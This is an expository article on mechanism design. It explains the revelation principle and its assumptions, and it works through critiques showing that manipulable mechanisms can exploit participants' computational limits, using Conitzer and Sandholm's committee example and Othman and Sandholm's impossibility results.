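# Mechanisms that exploit participants' computational limits, and critiques of the revelation principle

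## The revelation principle and what it assumes about participants

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules for auctions, elections, markets and contracts when participants have private information and act in their own interest. Computer scientists face the same problem when they schedule jobs for many users or decide which advertisements appear on a web page. According to the field's central theorem, the revelation principle, if a set of rules produces some outcome when every participant plays optimally, a designer can produce the same outcome by asking participants for their private information under rules that make honesty their best policy. Economists have therefore mostly limited their search for good rules to those under which nobody gains by lying. But the proof assumes that participants can work out their best move, and since 2004 researchers have asked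 what a designer might gain when they cannot.

### Mechanisms, types and truthfulness

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome, and sometimes payments. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper to that year's economics prize, credits the idea to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to each possible collection of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are the bids, and the rule determines the winner and the price.

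A participant's type is its private information, usually its preferences. When a single painting is for sale, a bidder's type is the amount at which it values the painting. In a direct mechanism, each participant reports its type in a single step, but honest reporting may not be in its interest. The first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, is a direct mechanism because a bid amounts to a claim about the bidder's value. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing even when it wins, so bidders do better to bid less. A manipulation is a false report that gives a participant a better outcome than the truth would, and a mechanism is manipulable if some type of some participant has a manipulation.

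A truthful mechanism is a direct mechanism in which reporting the true type is optimal. Economists use two versions of "optimal". Write *g* for the rule that turns reports into outcomes, *t* for a participant's true type, *t′* for any false one, *r* for the reports of everybody else, and *u*(*t*, ·) for the utility that type *t* gets from an outcome. The mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies, or strategyproof, if for every participant

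*u*(*t*, *g*(*t*, *r*)) ≥ *u*(*t*, *g*(*t′*, *r*))

whatever *t*, *t′* and *r* may be. It is truthful in Bayes-Nash equilibrium if the inequality holds on average over *r*, given what the participant believes about the others' types and given that the others are honest. The Bayes-Nash condition is weaker, since a report that is best against every *r* is also best on average.

The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, is strategyproof. A bidder who could see all the other bids could either outbid the highest rival and pay that rival's bid, or lose. The bidder would want to win exactly when their value exceeds the rival's bid, and a truthful bid wins in exactly those cases.

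### The theorem and its proof

The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a truthful direct mechanism with the same outcomes. The direct mechanism is strategyproof if the original equilibrium is in dominant strategies, while for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, truthful reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, then independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and Myerson later developed its most general form.

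The proof consists of putting a program in front of the old mechanism. Participants no longer deal with the mechanism themselves. Each one tells the program its type, and the program then plays, on that participant's behalf, the strategy that a participant of that type would have played in equilibrium. In symbols, if *h* is the old outcome rule and *s*ᵢ is the strategy by which participant *i* chose its action, the new rule is

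*g*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *h*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ)).

Honest reports lead to the old outcome by construction. If a participant of type *t* claims to be *t′*, the program plays *s*ᵢ(*t′*) for it instead of *s*ᵢ(*t*). The participant gains nothing from this lie, because it could also have played *s*ᵢ(*t′*) in the old mechanism, where *s*ᵢ(*t*) was already its best choice. As Myerson (2007) puts it in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, in a rational equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

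A first-price auction between two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on 0 to 1 illustrates the device. In equilibrium, each bids half its value, according to Shah's slides for a university course on game theory. If a bidder with value *v* faces a rival who follows that rule, the rival's bid is uniform on 0 to ½. A bid of *b* then wins with probability 2*b*, so the expected gain is 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore bids 0.4, wins four times in five and expects to gain 0.32.

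With the program in front of the auction, bidders report their values, and the program halves each report and submits the result as a bid. The highest reporter wins and pays half its report. Against an honest rival, a report of *r* wins with probability *r*, and the bidder pays *r*/2 if it wins. Its expected gain is therefore *r*(*v* − *r*/2), which is largest at *r* = *v*. The bidder with value 0.8 again expects 0.32 if it is honest, and 0.30 if it reports either 0.6 or 1. The winner and price are the same as before. But the new auction is truthful only in the Bayes-Nash sense. If the bidder learned that its rival had reported 0.2, it would do better to report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1.

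The revelation principle lets economists establish limits on what any mechanism can achieve. Myerson takes a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $100 or $20, with all combinations equally likely. If a mediator asks for both values and recommends trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher, a seller with value $0 expects $30 from honesty but $45 from claiming $80, and so has a reason to lie. Among truthful plans that treat the two sides alike and never make anyone trade at a loss, the best one has the mediator refuse one trade in six when exactly one side is eager to deal (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100). Overall, a trade that would benefit both sides falls through with probability 1/12. By the revelation principle, no haggling protocol can do better in equilibrium under the same conditions, so economists don't have to examine every possible protocol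 to establish this limit.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that participants find their optimal strategies. Participants have no reason to lie to the program because it already plays the best strategy for each type, and outcomes stay the same because participants would have played that strategy themselves. In the auction above, the seller expects to receive 1/3 under either version if bidders play optimally. If neither bidder thinks of shading and both bid what the object is worth to them, the ordinary first-price auction brings in 2/3 on average, the expected value of the higher bid. The truthful version still brings in 1/3, because the program shades on behalf of people who would not have done so.

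If participants make mistakes, a designer who adapts the construction to them may be unable to keep both honesty optimal and the outcome unchanged. A program that plays the optimal strategy for participants keeps honesty optimal but changes the outcome. A program that copies their mistakes keeps the outcome, but a participant may then gain by claiming another type, because the action the program takes for that type may suit the participant better than their own mistake. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous badger (2014), argues in its comments that the best direct mechanisms assume participants would otherwise have manipulated optimally, so an ordinary bidding procedure could do better if people are occasionally honest.

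The proof also assumes that thinking and reporting take no time or effort. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* points out that participants may have to work to discover their own preferences. A full report of those preferences can also be impossibly long.

The designer must also know enough to write the program, and how much that is depends on the equilibrium. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes, works through an auction whose winner pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy, so the program can halve every report without any knowledge of the bidders, and the result is a second-price auction. In the first-price auction, halving is right only for two bidders with uniform values. With three such bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value. If the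 designer miscounted the bidders and still halved the reports, a bidder with value 0.6 facing two honest rivals would do best to report 0.8. Participants must also believe that the operator will run the program as announced and not use their reports against them, which is why Myerson's version of the proof has a "trustworthy" mediator.

Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem preserves only one equilibrium of the original mechanism, which the designer picks. Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, describes a first-price auction in which each bidder values the item at 2 or 2.5 and may bid only 1 or 2. It has three equilibria without randomization. In two of them, everybody bids the same amount and the winner is chosen at random, while in the third the item goes to whichever bidder values it more. The truthful mechanism can also have unwanted equilibria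 besides the honest one. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often read the principle as a sufficient condition for reaching an outcome when it is only a necessary one.

The theorem is still true when its conditions hold, but when they fail it gives a designer no reason to consider only truthful mechanisms. Whether that restriction rules out better mechanisms then has to be settled case by case. Hammond shows that a version of the principle survives at least one kind of bounded rationality, in which a participant builds a simplified model of the game and optimizes within it, provided that the model counts as part of the participant's type. Conitzer's statement that the principle "ceases to apply" once participants' rationality is bounded is therefore slightly too broad. But Hammond's version demands a lot of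 the designer, who must elicit participants' models as well as their preferences. It also assumes that participants can solve the simplified problem, which those short of computing power may be unable to do.

### Two targets of criticism

Critics of the revelation principle have aimed at two different things, and evidence for one criticism is not evidence for the other.

Some critiques reject the requirement that mechanisms be truthful but still have participants report their types in one step. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) began this line of work with a manipulable mechanism that never does worse than the best truthful one and does better whenever a participant fails to find the lie that would benefit it. The designer leaves some lies profitable and relies on their being hard to find.

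Other critics object to the single report itself. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, observes that complete reports may take a prohibitive amount of communication, and asks how little information a designer needs. For example, an auctioneer who raises the price step by step and asks only who is still interested does not need bidders to name an exact value. This criticism applies even if participants are good at lying, and a designer who accepts it may still want every answer to be honest.

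### Why voting cannot be made truthful

An auction designer can usually get truthful bids by giving up something else, but truthfulness is much harder to get in elections. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that with at least three candidates, at least two voters and no restriction on how voters may rank the candidates, every deterministic voting rule has at least one of three defects: some candidate can never win, one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Almost every rule that anyone would want to use has the third defect. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning does better to vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer.

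The revelation principle extends the impossibility theorem to elections with several rounds or unusual ballots. If such an election gave every voter a dominant strategy and avoided the other two defects, the program from the proof would turn it into a strategyproof rule that the theorem forbids. Randomness helps little. Gibbard later showed that a random rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over rules in which a single voter decides or only two candidates can win. *Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's thesis, lists two ways to avoid the problem, which are to restrict preferences or to use money. For example, if every voter has an ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they lie from it, choosing the median ideal point is strategyproof. Where neither approach is available, profitable lies will exist, and the remaining hope is that voters cannot find them.

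### Hard to find, and how often

Computer scientists make that hope precise with NP-hardness. They call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. Planning the shortest delivery round is a standard example. Ten stops can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two billion billion. Clever methods avoid trying every order, but no known method always avoids this kind of growth. Conitzer notes that a haulage firm may have to solve several such vehicle-routing problems to bid optimally for trucking jobs.

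NP-hardness describes the worst case. It is generally believed to mean that no method is fast on every instance, but a problem can be NP-hard even if the hard instances are rare and contrived. A voting rule can therefore be NP-hard to manipulate even though a simple program finds the profitable lie in ninety-nine elections out of a hundred. A designer who relies on voters failing to find their lies needs typical-case hardness, which means that most instances that arise in practice are hard. This is a far stronger property and far more difficult to prove, and Conitzer says that his own proofs that certain voting rules are hard to manipulate cover only the worst case.

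## A committee choice where a manipulable mechanism can beat every truthful one

Conitzer and Sandholm opened this line of work in 2004 with a mechanism that picks a committee of *k* people from a larger group, some of whom are friends. They state the problem for a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, which can be pictured as people and friendships. Two participants care about the outcome. One, the chair, has private preferences and reports them to the designer. The other, a colleague, reports nothing because the designer already knows the colleague's preferences.

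A committee is friendless if no two of its members are friends. The chair either wants one particular committee or is indifferent, which gives one type for each possible committee plus the indifferent type, all equally likely. The chair values the committee it wants at 4 if it is friendless and 3 if not. Any other committee is worth 1 if it is friendless and 0 if not, so even an indifferent chair slightly prefers a friendless one. The colleague has the opposite taste. The designer wants to maximize social welfare and may not use payments or randomization.

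| Chair's type | Outcome | Chair's utility | Colleague's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a friendless committee | That committee | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wants a committee with friends | That committee | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wants some other committee, or is indifferent | A friendless committee | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants some other committee, or is indifferent | A committee with friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |

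### The best truthful mechanism

A designer who knew the chair's preferences would grant every wish, because a granted wish yields welfare of 4 or 5 and any other committee yields at most 2. They would give an indifferent chair a committee with friends in it, because that yields welfare of 2 instead of 1. But if a friendless committee exists, this plan is manipulable, because an indifferent chair gets 0 by reporting honestly and 1 by claiming to want the friendless committee.

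The designer can remove that temptation by giving the indifferent chair a friendless committee, which lowers welfare by 1 unit for that type only. The designer could instead refuse friendless committees to chairs who want them, but each refusal lowers welfare by at least 2 units, from 4 to 2 or less. All types are equally likely, so even one refusal lowers expected welfare more than satisfying the indifferent chair does. Every optimal truthful mechanism therefore refuses none of the chairs who want friendless committees. It must then also give an indifferent chair a friendless committee whenever one exists, because otherwise the chair would lie to get one. Such a mechanism is truthful, since each type receives an outcome that it likes at least as much as any other.

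To run it, the designer must find a committee of *k* people in which no two are friends, or establish that there is none. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Checking a proposed committee of ten is easy because it has only 45 pairs, but finding one is harder because fifty people can form about ten billion committees of that size.

### The manipulable mechanism

Conitzer and Sandholm's alternative also grants every wish, but it gives an indifferent chair a committee with friends in it. The designer can pick one without any search, by taking two people who are friends and filling the other seats with anybody. The chair still reports a type once, in a single step, so the mechanism is direct although it is not truthful. (The same paper has a separate result on mechanisms with several steps.)

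A chair who wants a particular committee gets it by reporting honestly and so has no reason to lie. Only an indifferent chair can manipulate the mechanism, by claiming to want a committee in which no two members are friends. But the chair must name such a committee, and finding one is the NP-hard problem that the designer faced before.

If the chair finds a friendless committee and asks for it, welfare is 1, the same as under the best truthful mechanism. If one exists but the chair fails to find it, welfare is 2. If none exists, the two mechanisms produce the same welfare. So the manipulable mechanism never does worse than the best truthful one and sometimes does better.

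This works even if the chair is not honest. Othman and Sandholm retell the example with a manager and a team in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*. They warn that participants who cannot find their best lie may submit a guess instead of the truth. A wrong guess does no harm here, because an indifferent chair who asks for a committee that turns out to contain friends gets that committee, and welfare is again 2.

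Only the chair reports, so the chair has no other reports to form beliefs about. Truthfulness in dominant strategies is therefore the same as truthfulness in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the result applies to both versions of the revelation principle.

The example also shows where the usual argument for truthful mechanisms fails. *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, a 2002 paper, set manipulable mechanisms aside because "we can quickly construct a nonmanipulable mechanism" that performs identically, using the program from the proof of the revelation principle. For the committee problem, that program is quick to describe but slow to run, because whenever a chair reports indifference, it has to find the chair's best lie, which means finding a friendless committee.

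### Three people and two friendships

The smallest interesting case has three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, and committees of two. Suppose *a* and *b* are friends, and so are *b* and *c*. The only committee without a pair of friends is then *a* and *c*. There are four possible types, each with probability 1/4. Three have different wishes and the fourth is indifferent.

| Chair's type | Best truthful mechanism | Manipulable mechanism, lie missed | Manipulable mechanism, lie found |
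|---|---|---|---|
| Wants *a* and *b* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants *b* and *c* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants *a* and *c* | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected welfare | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

No real chair would overlook the friendless pair among three people, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic. When the chair fails to find the lie, the chair's expected utility falls from 2.75 to 2.50, while the colleague's rises from 1.00 to 1.50. The designer does better because the colleague gains more than the chair loses.

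### The two gains

Conitzer and Sandholm claim two advantages for the manipulable mechanism. It moves the hard computation from the designer to the chair, and the designer loses nothing if the chair manages to do it.

Moving the computation matters because a designer who cannot solve the independent set problem cannot run the best truthful mechanism. Such a designer usually settles for a truthful mechanism that is easier to run but does less well. In the three-person case, for example, the designer could give anyone who asks for a friendless committee a committee with friends instead. This mechanism is truthful because no report leads to a friendless committee, and it requires no search. But welfare is now 2 instead of 4 when the chair wants *a* and *c*, so expected welfare is 3.50. In a larger group where the designer could not find the friendless committee, the manipulable mechanism would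 be easy to run and would do at least as well as both this workable truthful mechanism and the better truthful one that nobody can run.

The "nothing lost" property means the designer doesn't have to bet that participants will fail to lie successfully, as designers who rely on the difficulty of lying usually do. If the chair has unlimited computing power, welfare only falls back to the level of the best truthful mechanism. An honest chair also never ends up with negative utility, so nobody has to be forced to take part.

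Social welfare as defined here leaves out the time and money a chair may spend looking for a friendless committee. The lie is worth 1 unit to the chair, so a chair might reasonably spend up to 1 unit on finding it. If the search succeeds, the outcome is the same as under the truthful mechanism, but the chair has also spent time and money on the search. Whether the designer loses nothing then depends on whether the designer could have done the same search with less of both.

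The designer also needs chairs with wishes to keep reporting them honestly. A chair who wants one committee but asks for another, out of a vague belief that lying helps, reduces welfare by at least 2 units. Under a truthful mechanism, the designer can simply advise everyone to be honest, but under the manipulable one, the designer can give that advice only to chairs who have a wish. Othman and Sandholm suggest publishing the list of types for which honesty is optimal, and assume that participants of those types will then be honest. That seems reasonable for a mechanism with a single manipulable type, though the indifferent chair could infer from the list that a beneficial lie may exist.

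### Payments and lotteries

Conitzer and Sandholm leave open whether their result extends to designers who may use payments or randomization. For this example, the utilities in the first table are enough to work out the answer. The calculations from here on are not Conitzer and Sandholm's.

Payments remove the manipulable mechanism's advantage. Suppose the chair must pay the colleague 2 units whenever the committee is friendless, which equals the colleague's loss from such a committee. A chair who wants a friendless committee still asks for it and keeps 4 − 2 = 2. An indifferent chair would get 1 − 2 = −1 by asking for one and 0 by being honest, so he no longer gains by lying. The designer can therefore grant every request for a friendless committee and give an indifferent chair a committee with friends, and every chair will be honest. In the three-person case expected welfare is 4.00 however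 clever the chair is, and the designer never has to search for anything. The payment doesn't affect welfare, since the colleague receives what the chair pays. Any price between 1 and 4 would work. This example therefore doesn't separate manipulable from truthful mechanisms when payments are available, though another might.

Lotteries, on the other hand, change nothing. Suppose the designer grants a wish for *a* and *c* only with probability *q* and otherwise picks a committee with friends. By lying, an indifferent chair could get the friendless committee with probability *q*, so honesty must give the indifferent chair at least the same chance. The chair who wants *a* and *c* then brings expected welfare of 2 + 2*q*, and the indifferent chair brings 2 − *q*. Averaged over the four types, welfare is

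(5 + 5 + 2 + 2*q* + 2 − *q*)/4 = (14 + *q*)/4,

which is largest when *q* is 1. The best truthful lottery is therefore no lottery at all. The same reasoning works with more than one friendless committee, because each additional one gives the designer a further reason to raise *q*.

The example depends on the ban on payments, while the ban on randomization is only a convenience. Elections and committee appointments usually exclude payments, but in an auction the designer would have to explain why participants can't be charged for the harm they cause others.

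### The size of the gain

Write *N* for the number of possible committees. The manipulable mechanism does better only when the chair is indifferent, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and then by 1 unit. So if a friendless committee exists and an indifferent chair never finds it, the expected gain is

1/(*N* + 1).

For three people and committees of two, the gain is 1/4. Ten people can form 120 committees of three, which makes the gain 1/121, or about 0.008. With fifty people and committees of ten, it is about one ten-billionth of a unit, while expected welfare is between 4 and 5. The chair is likely to miss the lie only if there are very many committees to search, and the gain shrinks in proportion to their number, so it is too small to matter when the search is hard.

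The theorem still holds, since its conclusion is only that the manipulable mechanism does strictly better. Othman and Sandholm call the setting "artificial". But the equal probabilities are a choice, and the gain might be larger if indifferent chairs were more common.

Let *p* be the probability that the chair is indifferent, and let *F* be the combined probability of all types that want a friendless committee. If an indifferent chair always misses the lie, the gain is *p*. The proof, however, limits how large *p* can be. It relies on the best truthful mechanism granting all wishes, and the alternative is to refuse every friendless committee. Refusing them all loses 2 units whenever the chair wants one, or 2*F* on average, and gains 1 unit whenever the chair is indifferent, or *p* on average. Refusing only some of them is pointless, because the indifferent chair could still claim one of the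 others. Granting all wishes is therefore strictly better only if

*p* < 2*F*.

Equal probabilities satisfy this condition whenever a friendless committee exists, since *p* is then 1/(*N* + 1) and *F* is at least as large.

If *p* is greater than 2*F*, the manipulable mechanism does worse than the best truthful one when the chair finds the lie. Suppose that in the three-person case the chair is indifferent with probability 0.7 and each wish has probability 0.1. The best truthful mechanism now refuses the friendless pair and achieves 2.6. The manipulable mechanism achieves 2.8 if the chair misses the lie but only 2.1 if the chair finds it, so the designer benefits from using it only if the chair is likely enough to miss the lie.

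The condition also makes a large gain suspicious. *F* must be more than half of *p*, so if *p* is large, chairs who want a friendless committee must be fairly common. Someone who can draw types at random from the prior, the list of types with their probabilities, can then find a friendless committee by drawing types and checking the committee each one wants. On average this takes 1/*F* draws, which is fewer than 2/*p*, and that limit falls as the gain grows. For a gain of 0.01, the search takes fewer than 200 draws on average, which a laptop would do in an instant.

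### Hiding the committee

This argument has a gap, because it assumes that people can draw from the prior after seeing who is friends with whom. A designer could look for a setting where everybody knows how types and friendships arise, but nobody can infer people's likely wishes from the friendships.

Suppose a hidden committee of *k* people is drawn at random from *n* people. No two members are friends, and a fair coin toss decides whether each remaining pair are friends. The designer and the chair both know this procedure and can see all the friendships, but the designer doesn't know who is on the committee. With probability 0.4, the chair knows who is on it and wants exactly that committee. Otherwise, the chair is indifferent and knows no more than the designer.

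The condition holds, since 0.6 is less than 0.8. Provided the hidden committee is the only friendless one of its size, the best truthful mechanism achieves 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The manipulable one achieves 2.2 if an indifferent chair finds the hidden committee and 2.8 if not. Refusing friendless committees, which is the truthful option that needs no search, achieves 2.0. The gain of 0.6 is now more than a quarter of total welfare, and it does not shrink as the group grows. Running the procedure again does not help an indifferent chair, because each run produces a new set of friendships along with a new hidden committee. (With other probabilities the gain could come close to 2/3 but not reach it, because *p* must stay below 2*F* and the two cannot add up to more than 1.)

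How hard it is to find the hidden committee depends on the planted clique problem in computer science, where the task is to find a clique that has been added to a random network. A clique is a group in which everybody is connected to everybody else. No two members of a friendless committee are friends, so they form a clique in the network that links strangers. If a fair coin decides whether each pair are friends or strangers, the two kinds of link are interchangeable, and finding the committee is the same problem as finding a planted clique.

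A random network of *n* people contains cliques of about 2 log₂ *n* members by chance, so a planted clique stands out only if it is larger. Fast algorithms are known only for cliques whose size is at least some constant multiple of √*n* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*). Between these two sizes, an exhaustive search would succeed, but most specialists believe that no fast algorithm does. The evidence includes proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail in this range, among them certain random searches and a powerful class of optimization methods.

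Unlike NP-hardness, this conjecture is about typical cases. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) call it the oldest and arguably the best-studied conjecture of its kind, and they rely on it, together with a second conjecture, for an encryption scheme. In their version, for some clique size below √*n*, no reasonably fast algorithm can tell a network with a planted clique from an ordinary random one with an advantage of more than 1/3. The advantage is the difference between how often the algorithm reports a planted clique in the two cases. A chair who could find the hidden committee with probability *q* would have an advantage of almost *q*, because ordinary random networks hardly ever contain a friendless committee that large. So if the conjecture is right, an indifferent chair in a large enough group fails at least about two thirds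 of the time, and the expected gain is at least roughly 0.4.

If the conjecture holds, another prior can therefore enlarge the gain without giving the answer away, but only in very large groups. The range between 2 log₂ *n* and √*n* exists only above 256 people. For a group of 100, the two numbers are about 13 and 10, so the range is empty. Among 1,000 people it runs from 20 to about 32. Even a committee of 20 is larger than 0.61 × √*n*, the size above which a known method finds planted cliques in little more time than it takes to read the list of friendships. That guarantee concerns very large networks and may not hold exactly at 1,000, but a designer could not safely assume that it fails. A hidden committee of 100 among a million people is much safer, because Kunisky and Mao's improved algorithms would need on the order of *n* to the power 4.2 steps, or about 10²⁵, to find it.

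Real friendships don't follow coin tosses either. People make friends through neighbours and workplaces, and a group of strangers might be easier to spot in such a network than in a random one. The conjecture doesn't cover such networks, and small changes to the problem can make it easy to solve. Ghosal and colleagues mention that other researchers found a fast attack on an earlier encryption scheme inspired by a planted clique in a modified random network.

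Once a chair asks for the hidden committee and gets it, everyone can also see who is on it, and later chairs can ask for it without searching. Suppose a new chair takes over each year while the friendships stay the same. The designer gains 1 unit in a given year only if that year's chair and all previous ones were indifferent, which has probability 0.6 in the first year, 0.36 in the second and about 0.08 in the fifth. The expected total over all years is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units. Each year's report is in effect one more draw from the prior, so with other probabilities the expected total is *p*/*F*, which the condition on the prior keeps below 2.

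## Limits on the advantage of manipulable mechanisms

The committee example proves that a manipulable mechanism can match the best truthful one against a participant who lies well and beat it against one who doesn't. Othman and Sandholm asked in 2008 how many other settings allow this. Their main result is that no mechanism can have this property if any participant has more than one type with its own reason to lie.

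### Two conditions

Othman and Sandholm consider designers who want to maximize

*V*(*o*) = *γ*₁*u*₁(*o*) + … + *γ*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*) + *m*(*o*).

Here *o* is the outcome, *u*ᵢ is participant *i*'s utility, *γ*ᵢ is the weight the designer gives it, and *m* is anything else the designer cares about. For social welfare, every weight is 1 and *m* is zero. For a seller who cares only about revenue, every weight is zero and *m* is the sum of the payments. Affine welfare is broader than social welfare because it allows any positive weights and any *m* that is never negative.

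A manipulable mechanism is manipulation-optimal if it meets two conditions:

- No loss: if everybody plays optimally, the outcomes are those of an optimal truthful mechanism.
- Windfall: if anybody misses their best manipulation and the outcome changes as a result, *V* is strictly higher.

The windfall condition requires the designer to gain whenever a participant fails to find the best lie, whether the participant then tells the truth, tries a worse lie or reports something at random. The designer therefore never has to predict how people will go wrong. The only mistake the condition leaves out is lying when the truth is the best report, which Othman and Sandholm assume never happens.

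In the no-loss condition, a truthful mechanism is optimal if no other truthful mechanism does at least as well for every combination of types and better for some. An optimal mechanism need not have the highest average performance. The manipulable mechanism in the three-person committee example therefore counts as manipulation-optimal even when the chair is indifferent with probability 0.7. At that probability, however, if the chair finds the lie, the mechanism does worse on average than a truthful mechanism that refuses the friendless pair.

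### At most one manipulable type

Suppose a participant has two manipulable types, *a* and *b*. Given the others' reports, type *a*'s best lie leads to outcome *A*, and type *b*'s best lie leads to a different outcome *B*. Othman and Sandholm call such types distinct. Let *γ* be this participant's weight and *R*(*o*) be the rest of *V*(*o*), namely the other participants' weighted utilities and *m*(*o*).

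Type *a* might submit type *b*'s lie by mistake and end up with *B*. The windfall condition then requires

*γu*ₐ(*B*) + *R*(*B*) > *γu*ₐ(*A*) + *R*(*A*).

Type *b* might make the opposite mistake and end up with *A*, so the condition also requires

*γu*_b(*A*) + *R*(*A*) > *γu*_b(*B*) + *R*(*B*).

Adding the two inequalities cancels every *R* and leaves

*γ*[*u*ₐ(*B*) − *u*ₐ(*A*)] + *γ*[*u*_b(*A*) − *u*_b(*B*)] > 0.

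But *A* is the best outcome that type *a* can get, and *B* is the best that type *b* can get, so neither bracket can be positive. Their sum can't be positive either, so no mechanism meets the windfall condition if a participant has two distinct manipulable types.

Neither mistake benefits the participant, so everything else the designer cares about must improve both when *B* replaces *A* and when *A* replaces *B*. This is impossible because *R* does not depend on the participant's type.

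The first-price auction has many manipulable types, and some mistakes in it hurt the seller. In the earlier case of two bidders with uniform values, the seller gains if both forget to shade their bids. But if both shade too much, bidding a quarter of their value, the seller receives only 1/6 on average instead of 1/3. Othman and Sandholm prove that in every mechanism with distinct manipulable types, at least one possible mistake does not benefit the designer.

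### Where such mechanisms exist

If each participant has at most one manipulable type, whether a manipulable mechanism has an advantage depends on the designer's objective and on whether the participants are interchangeable. Participants are interchangeable if they have the same payoffs and the mechanism counts their reports without regard to who made them.

| Who reports | Social welfare | Affine welfare |
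|---|---|---|
| One participant | Impossible | Possible |
| Several, who may differ | Possible | Possible |
| Several, interchangeable | Impossible in dominant strategies | Possible |

With one participant, social welfare is that participant's utility, which can't rise when the participant fails to find the best lie. The committee example avoids this limit because Othman and Sandholm count the colleague's utility as part of *m*, which makes the objective affine welfare. Only the indifferent chair is manipulable in the example, and any failure to find the lie leads to a committee with friends, which the designer prefers.

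Othman and Sandholm construct a two-person game for the case where there are several participants and the objective is social welfare. The players, row and column, each have type *a* or *a′*, and their two reports select one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Reports (row, column) | Row's utility as *a* / as *a′* | Column's utility as *a* / as *a′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o*₁ | *a′*, *a′* | 1 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
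| *o*₂ | *a′*, *a* | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| *o*₃ | *a*, *a′* | 0 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
| *o*₄ | *a*, *a* | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Reporting *a′* is a dominant strategy for everybody. If row is of type *a*, for example, reporting *a′* brings 1 instead of 0 when column reports *a′*, and 4 instead of 3 when column reports *a*. Type *a* is therefore manipulable and type *a′* is not. Optimal play always leads to *o*₁. Adding the two utilities gives social welfare for each pair of true types:

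| Outcome | Both are *a* | Row is *a*, column is *a′* | Row is *a′*, column is *a* | Both are *a′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o*₁ | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| *o*₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *o*₃ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| *o*₄ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If both are of type *a* and both miss the lie, the outcome is *o*₄ and welfare rises from 2 to 3. If only row misses it, welfare is 3, and if only column does, it is 4. In the mixed pairs, a miss raises welfare from 5 to 6 or from 4 to 5. If all four pairs are equally likely, average welfare is 4.5 when everybody finds the lie and 5.25 when nobody does.

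The no-loss condition requires that no truthful mechanism improve on always choosing *o*₁. A better mechanism would have to keep *o*₁ for two participants of type *a′*, since no other outcome brings 7. If row is of type *a* and column of type *a′*, only *o*₃ would raise welfare, but row gets 0 from it and could get 1 by claiming to be *a′*. In the opposite case only *o*₂ would raise welfare, and column would have the same reason to lie. The mechanism must therefore choose *o*₁ in both cases. If both participants are of type *a*, each can then force *o*₁, which is worth 1, by claiming to be *a′*. Every other outcome gives one of them 0, so the mechanism must choose *o*₁ here too.

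This argument assumes that the designer can't use lotteries or payments, which Othman and Sandholm do not discuss here. A designer could toss a coin between *o*₂ and *o*₃ when both report *a*, and choose *o*₁ otherwise. Two participants of type *a* would then expect 2 and 1.5, so neither would want to force *o*₁. A participant of type *a′* would also report honestly, since claiming to be *a* would give row 2.5 instead of 3 and column 3 instead of 4. This mechanism is truthful and raises welfare from 2 to 3.5 when both are of type *a*. With payments, the designer could choose *o*₂ in that case and have row pay column 2.5, which is also truthful and raises welfare to 4.

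The example also relies on participants of type *a′* never making mistakes. If both participants are of type *a′* and one or both report *a*, welfare drops from 7 to 5, 6 or 0.

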